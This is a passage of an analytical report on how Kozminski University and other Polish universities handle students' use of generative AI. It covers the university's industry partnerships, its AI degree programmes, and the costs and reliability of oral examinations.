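Larger surveys are older. Ravšelj and colleagues surveyed 23,218 students in 109 countries in early 2024, so their results are better evidence of how students first took up ChatGPT than of how they use it now. Berniak-Wozny, Kowalska-Jarnot and colleagues (2026) surveyed 859 students in Poland between February and May 2025. They asked what benefits students perceived, which does not measure learning.

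For *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Study Practices* (2026), edited by Aleksander Cywiński and Wojciech Walat, a Polish research team asked students whether they were afraid to tell their lecturers that they use AI, a disclosure that rules like Kozminski's require. The researchers taught these students themselves, so the most fearful had reason to be guarded in their answers. The researchers do not claim that their results apply to Polish students in general.

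Kozminski doesn't appear to have published a comparable survey of its own students. It could usefully ask them where they learn about AI. In the Warsaw survey, 79% of students had come across AI in class, but only 9% named classes as their main source of knowledge about it. Far more had taught themselves (44%) or relied on social media (39%).

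## AI tools, training and oral examinations, 2024–2026

In 2023 Kozminski advised lecturers to use ChatGPT in class, but its recommendations included no tools or training apart from a planned knowledge base. In 2025 it announced agreements with the American companies Microsoft and Coursera to provide both. It also teaches AI in two degree programmes, which Przegalińska helps to lead. However, its published rules for students do not seem to have changed.

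### The Microsoft and Coursera agreements

On 30 May 2025 Kozminski University (2025) announced an expanded partnership with Microsoft, formalised earlier that year. Microsoft agreed to run workshops for university staff on Copilot for Microsoft 365, an AI assistant that works inside programs such as Word and Outlook. Most of the stated benefits are administrative, such as automating repetitive tasks and managing data. The university also expects Microsoft to help it develop teaching tools, but named none.

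Mazurek said the partnership gives both students and staff access to new technology, but the university specified training only for staff. It did not say whether students would get Copilot or whether staff had to attend the workshops.

Giving students Copilot could make the disclosure rule harder to follow. Students know they have used a chatbot when they open its website, but an assistant inside a word processor may correct a comma, rephrase a sentence or draft a page, and they could easily lose track of what they ought to mark. Kozminski wrote its recommendations before Microsoft released this kind of tool.

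The agreement with Coursera, an online course platform, covers more people. On 24 June 2025 Kozminski University (2025) said that students in all programmes, alumni and faculty would get access to Coursera Career Academy, where they can earn professional certificates from companies such as Google, IBM and SAP. Lecturers may use Coursera material in their own courses and also get an AI tool for creating courses. The university did not make any of this compulsory. The academy offers general career training, so a student could use it heavily and learn little about AI.

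Both announcements describe plans and give no figures on use. Neither mentions Przegalińska. She was vice-rector for innovation at the time, so she may well have been involved in the agreements, but the university quoted no one from Kozminski except Mazurek.

### The AI degree courses

Przegalińska's role in the university's AI courses is much clearer. She leads a three-year, full-time programme taught in English, according to Kozminski University's *Bachelor in Management and Artificial Intelligence*. Apart from electives, the programme lists 16 courses related to AI and 19 related to management. Many of the AI courses are technical, including two on Python programming and one on advanced machine learning. Only "Generative Artificial Intelligence for Managers" has generative AI in its title. "Critical Thinking" is listed as a management course.

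She is also one of two leaders of a specialisation within the master's degree in management. Kozminski University's *Artificial Intelligence in Business Major* describes the specialisation as suited to people with two to four years' experience in technology. European Union funding helps pay for access to two online learning platforms, DataCamp and CampusAI, and for workshops on creativity and on designing how people interact with machines. The university runs the specialisation only if at least 17 students sign up.

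Part-time students on the major take most of their classes online, but they must attend two three-day sessions in Warsaw each semester and sit their examinations on campus. The university gives no reason for holding the examinations there and does not say whether they are oral or written. In either case, passing off a chatbot's answer as one's own is much harder in a supervised room than at home.

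These programmes reach students who have already chosen to study AI. Neither they nor the two agreements require a law or finance student at Kozminski to learn about it. The university may have compulsory AI classes elsewhere in its curriculum. If it does not, the students who miss out include many who use chatbots every week and are self-taught.

### The Paris summit and the rules since 2023

Franjo Mlinaric, a professor at Kozminski, contributed to a summit on AI in higher education that ESCP Business School held in Paris on 17–18 March 2026 (Kozminski University, 2026). He argued that universities can treat the EU AI Act as a strategic opportunity as well as a set of requirements. In his view, a university that governs AI well can compete better and strengthen its position with accreditation bodies.

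Mlinaric also chaired a session and wrote a paper on how universities manage AI, according to ESCP Business School's *Proceedings of the AI in Higher Education Summit 2026* (2026). Przegalińska is not listed as an author or session chair. The closest connection to her is a paper by Barbara Domaradzka on EUonAIR, the university alliance that Przegalińska helps to coordinate. The summit had a session on trust in assessment, but that was not Mlinaric's subject, and his contribution did not change anything for Kozminski's students.

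Kozminski University does not appear to have published a rector's order or a thesis rule on AI since 2023. The recommendations it reposted in June 2023 therefore seem to be its latest public policy, three and a half years later. It may also have unpublished internal rules.

Other universities have published more detailed rules. In February 2026, the University of Lodz (2026) issued a rector's regulation on AI in teaching and in the award of degrees. The University of Gdańsk's notes on filling in the thesis declaration (*objasnienia dotyczace wypelnienia oswiadczenia o samodzielnym przygotowaniu pracy dyplomowej*) specify the form of disclosure, which Kozminski left open. Students there name the AI tool, what they used it for and the range of pages where they used it.

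National rules are unlikely to fill the gap soon. Poland's science ministry said in October 2026 that it was not preparing guidelines on students' use of AI, according to *Czy student może korzystać z AI?* (2026) ("May a student use AI?") in the newspaper Rzeczpospolita. The ministry holds universities responsible for checking what their students have learned. The Polish Accreditation Committee, which evaluates the quality of teaching, has no separate criteria for AI, but it does look at whether a university's way of checking students' learning is credible.

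### What students need to learn

Przegalińska's case for AI literacy starts from how easy the tools have become to use. In Science in Poland's *Przegalińska*, she said that AI is now as accessible as it can be and that "there are no barriers related to competences here". Users do not have to program, because they can rely on their ability to hold a conversation. She was taking part in a technology conference on 4–5 June, almost certainly in 2025, since she said ChatGPT had been released two and a half years earlier.

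People who can easily get answers from AI still need training, because they also have to judge whether the answers are right. A first-year student can have a chatbot analyse a company's accounts within a minute and have no idea whether the analysis is correct. When everyone can get an answer, the useful skill is judging it. Przegalińska did not make this argument explicitly, but what she said about students is consistent with it.

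She said it was fine for students to use AI as "a kind of tutor" that helps them prepare, but that those who have it do the work for them "ultimately lose out because they will not learn things". She also said researchers must find out where AI is really valuable and where it only helps them collect publications.

In practice, it can be hard to notice when a student stops using a chatbot as a tutor and starts using it as a substitute for her own work. A student might ask it to explain a concept, then to give an example, and then to write a paragraph that applies the concept to her case study. Each request is a small step from the one before, but by the last she is delegating the work.

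Przegalińska has said less about exactly what students should learn. She introduces the bachelor's programme as a "mix" of management, data science and AI, including programming in several languages. In her introduction to the master's major, she writes that everyone benefits when more people "feel confident in using AI". That is doubtful as stated, because a confident user who cannot check an answer may do more damage than a hesitant one. If the programming courses are for people who will build or manage AI systems and not only talk to them, they are consistent with her view that technical skill is no longer a barrier.

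### Whether AI weakens thinking

On 20 July 2026 the weekly *Polityka* released a podcast in which Przegalińska discussed whether AI makes people worse at thinking and how chatbots could support critical thinking. Cieśla, the host, lists both subjects in her written summary but does not give Przegalińska's answers. Judging by the earlier remarks about tutors and delegation, Przegalińska probably thinks the effect depends on whether the student or the chatbot does the thinking.

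Tymoteusz Doligalski, who studies the digital economy at SGH Warsaw School of Economics, told Rzeczpospolita that in some of his classes he encourages students to look for answers with generative AI. They then have to choose the best answers and justify their choice. This gives them practice in checking answers, which beginners find hardest. If they prepare the justification at home, a chatbot can write it for them, so the exercise works best when they have to explain their choice in person.

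### The case for oral examinations

The same reasoning supports oral examinations. According to Cieśla, Przegalińska says universities are switching to them with growing conviction because it is hard to confirm that students wrote their papers themselves. Universities are also giving up some mass tests, which students can easily photograph and share. Cieśla concludes that honest teaching and testing depend on direct contact between teacher and student.

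Przegalińska was describing a trend, and the summary does not give figures for how many universities have switched. Cieśla does not report that Kozminski has. The university's 2023 recommendations do not specify a form of examination, so lecturers can follow them using either oral or supervised written examinations.

Oral examinations are a good way to check authorship, because a student who sits opposite an examiner without a phone or an earpiece has to produce the answers herself. But an essay also tests whether she can find sources, build a long argument and revise it, and fifteen minutes of questions test little of that. Many of Kozminski's graduates will have to write reports at work, so the university has a reason to keep some written assignments.

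### What they would cost

Oral examinations sound expensive, but for a course with 300 students they can take less time than essays:

| Method | Examiner hours |
|---|---|
| Essays, 20 minutes each to mark | 100 |
| Oral examinations, 15 minutes each, one examiner | 75 |
| The same, with 5 minutes between students | 100 |
| Oral examinations, 15 minutes each, two examiners | 150 |
| The same, with 5 minutes between students | 200 |
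| Essays, plus a 15-minute conversation with 30 of the students | 107.5 |

With one examiner, the oral examinations take a quarter less time, but a five-minute gap between students to write down a mark and call in the next person eliminates that saving. A second examiner doubles the staff time.

Oral examinations are also harder to schedule than essay marking because students and examiners have to meet. One examiner working six hours a day would need twelve and a half days to complete 75 hours of examinations, and by the second day students would know the first day's questions. To prevent that, the university would need a large stock of questions or several examiners working at once. Either would make it more likely that some students face a harder examination than others.

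The examiner time needed across the university depends mainly on how many oral examinations each student takes. Kozminski University's *2025 Sharing Information on Progress (SIP) Report* (2025) lists 8,000 students and 503 faculty and staff. If each student took four 15-minute oral examinations in a session, with one examiner at each, the examinations would take 8,000 examiner hours. That is about 16 hours for each of the 503, but some of them are staff who don't teach. If only half of the 503 could examine, each would spend about 32 hours, or most of a working week. This is a lot but not impossible, especially as it would replace some marking.

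### Fairness and reliability

The saving is worth little if the marks are unfair, and Cieśla's summary contains no evidence about fairness. Some risks are clear anyway. An examiner cannot mark anonymously when the student is in the room. Nervous students may do worse than they deserve, and so may those who answer in a foreign language, as most Poles on Kozminski's English-language programmes would. Unless someone records the conversation, a student who appeals has little evidence. But an examiner can rephrase a question that a student has misunderstood, which no written paper allows.

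A short examination also covers only a small part of a course, so a student's mark depends partly on which questions come up. Reliability measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely students' marks in one examination would match their marks in another of the same kind. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* examinations as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the reliability of one. If *r* were 0.5 for a 15-minute oral examination, averaging two would raise reliability to 0.67 and averaging four would raise it to 0.8. Giving 300 students four examinations each would take 300 hours, three times as long as marking the essays.

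The 0.5 is only an illustration, and a single essay is not a very reliable measure either. The three experts who rated written work in Przegalińska's chewing gum experiment agreed only moderately.

The formula also suggests that a second examiner is more useful in a separate examination with new questions than on a panel. Both arrangements take the same 150 hours. Two examiners on a panel can balance out each other's severity, but separate examinations also reduce the effect of unlucky questions. The advantage of a panel is that it provides a witness if the student disputes what happened.

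An examiner needs much less precision to tell whether a student understands her own essay than to choose between two adjacent grades. This is a reason to grade the written work and use a conversation only to check who wrote it.

### Conversations, drafts and limits on delegation

Under the University of Warsaw's *Uchwala nr 29 w sprawie zasad korzystania na narzedzi SI* (2025), a resolution on AI in teaching that applies to lecturers at one faculty, a detector's result alone cannot prove a violation. Lecturers should first talk to the student about how she produced the work and what it says. Thesis supervisors at the University of Gdańsk may also check whether a student worked independently by holding an extra conversation or requesting a written explanation.

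Doing this with 30 of 300 students would add only 7.5 hours to the marking, but choosing the 30 is difficult. If a lecturer invites only students she suspects, she may pick the wrong ones, and every invitation amounts to an accusation. Drawing some of the names at random could reduce that problem.

Lecturers can also grade how students work. DELab UW's *GenAI in Higher Education*, which presents the results of a May 2025 conference at the University of Warsaw, recommends that universities shift the weight of assessment from the finished product towards the process. It also recommends setting tasks that show how a student reasons and having students help write the rules on AI. For the thesis chapter that ChatGPT drafted, an examiner would then grade the student's outline, her corrections and her reasons for them, as well as the final text.

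SGH has part of what process assessment requires. According to Rzeczpospolita, its students must keep their prompts and the AI's answers for most uses other than brainstorming and editing text, and a supervisor can ask to see them. Spending ten minutes on each of 300 such records would add 50 hours of marking. Students can also fake a record, because a chatbot can write an outline, a clumsy first draft and a list of corrections as easily as a finished essay. Process assessment is therefore more convincing when students do some of the work in class, where the lecturer can watch.

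Paweł Pyrka, who is responsible for digital innovation in education at SWPS University, wants to limit what people use AI for. In Rzeczpospolita's *Ekspert o świetnej pracy pisemnej studenta* (2026) ("Expert on a student's excellent written work"), he said that work done with AI can create an illusion of competence, so universities have to rethink how they check knowledge and skills. He would let AI do calculations or analyse large data sets for academic work, as long as a person interprets the results. He objects to using it to write the text, especially in the social sciences and humanities, where he considers writing part of thinking. By that standard, the student should not have let ChatGPT draft her fifteen pages, however carefully she revised them.

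Pyrka accepts that the limits of independent work are blurred and that some people will not notice how little they have contributed. He also points out that people with more money can pay for better AI tools and may get better texts from them. A supervised oral examination removes most of that advantage, at least during the exam itself.
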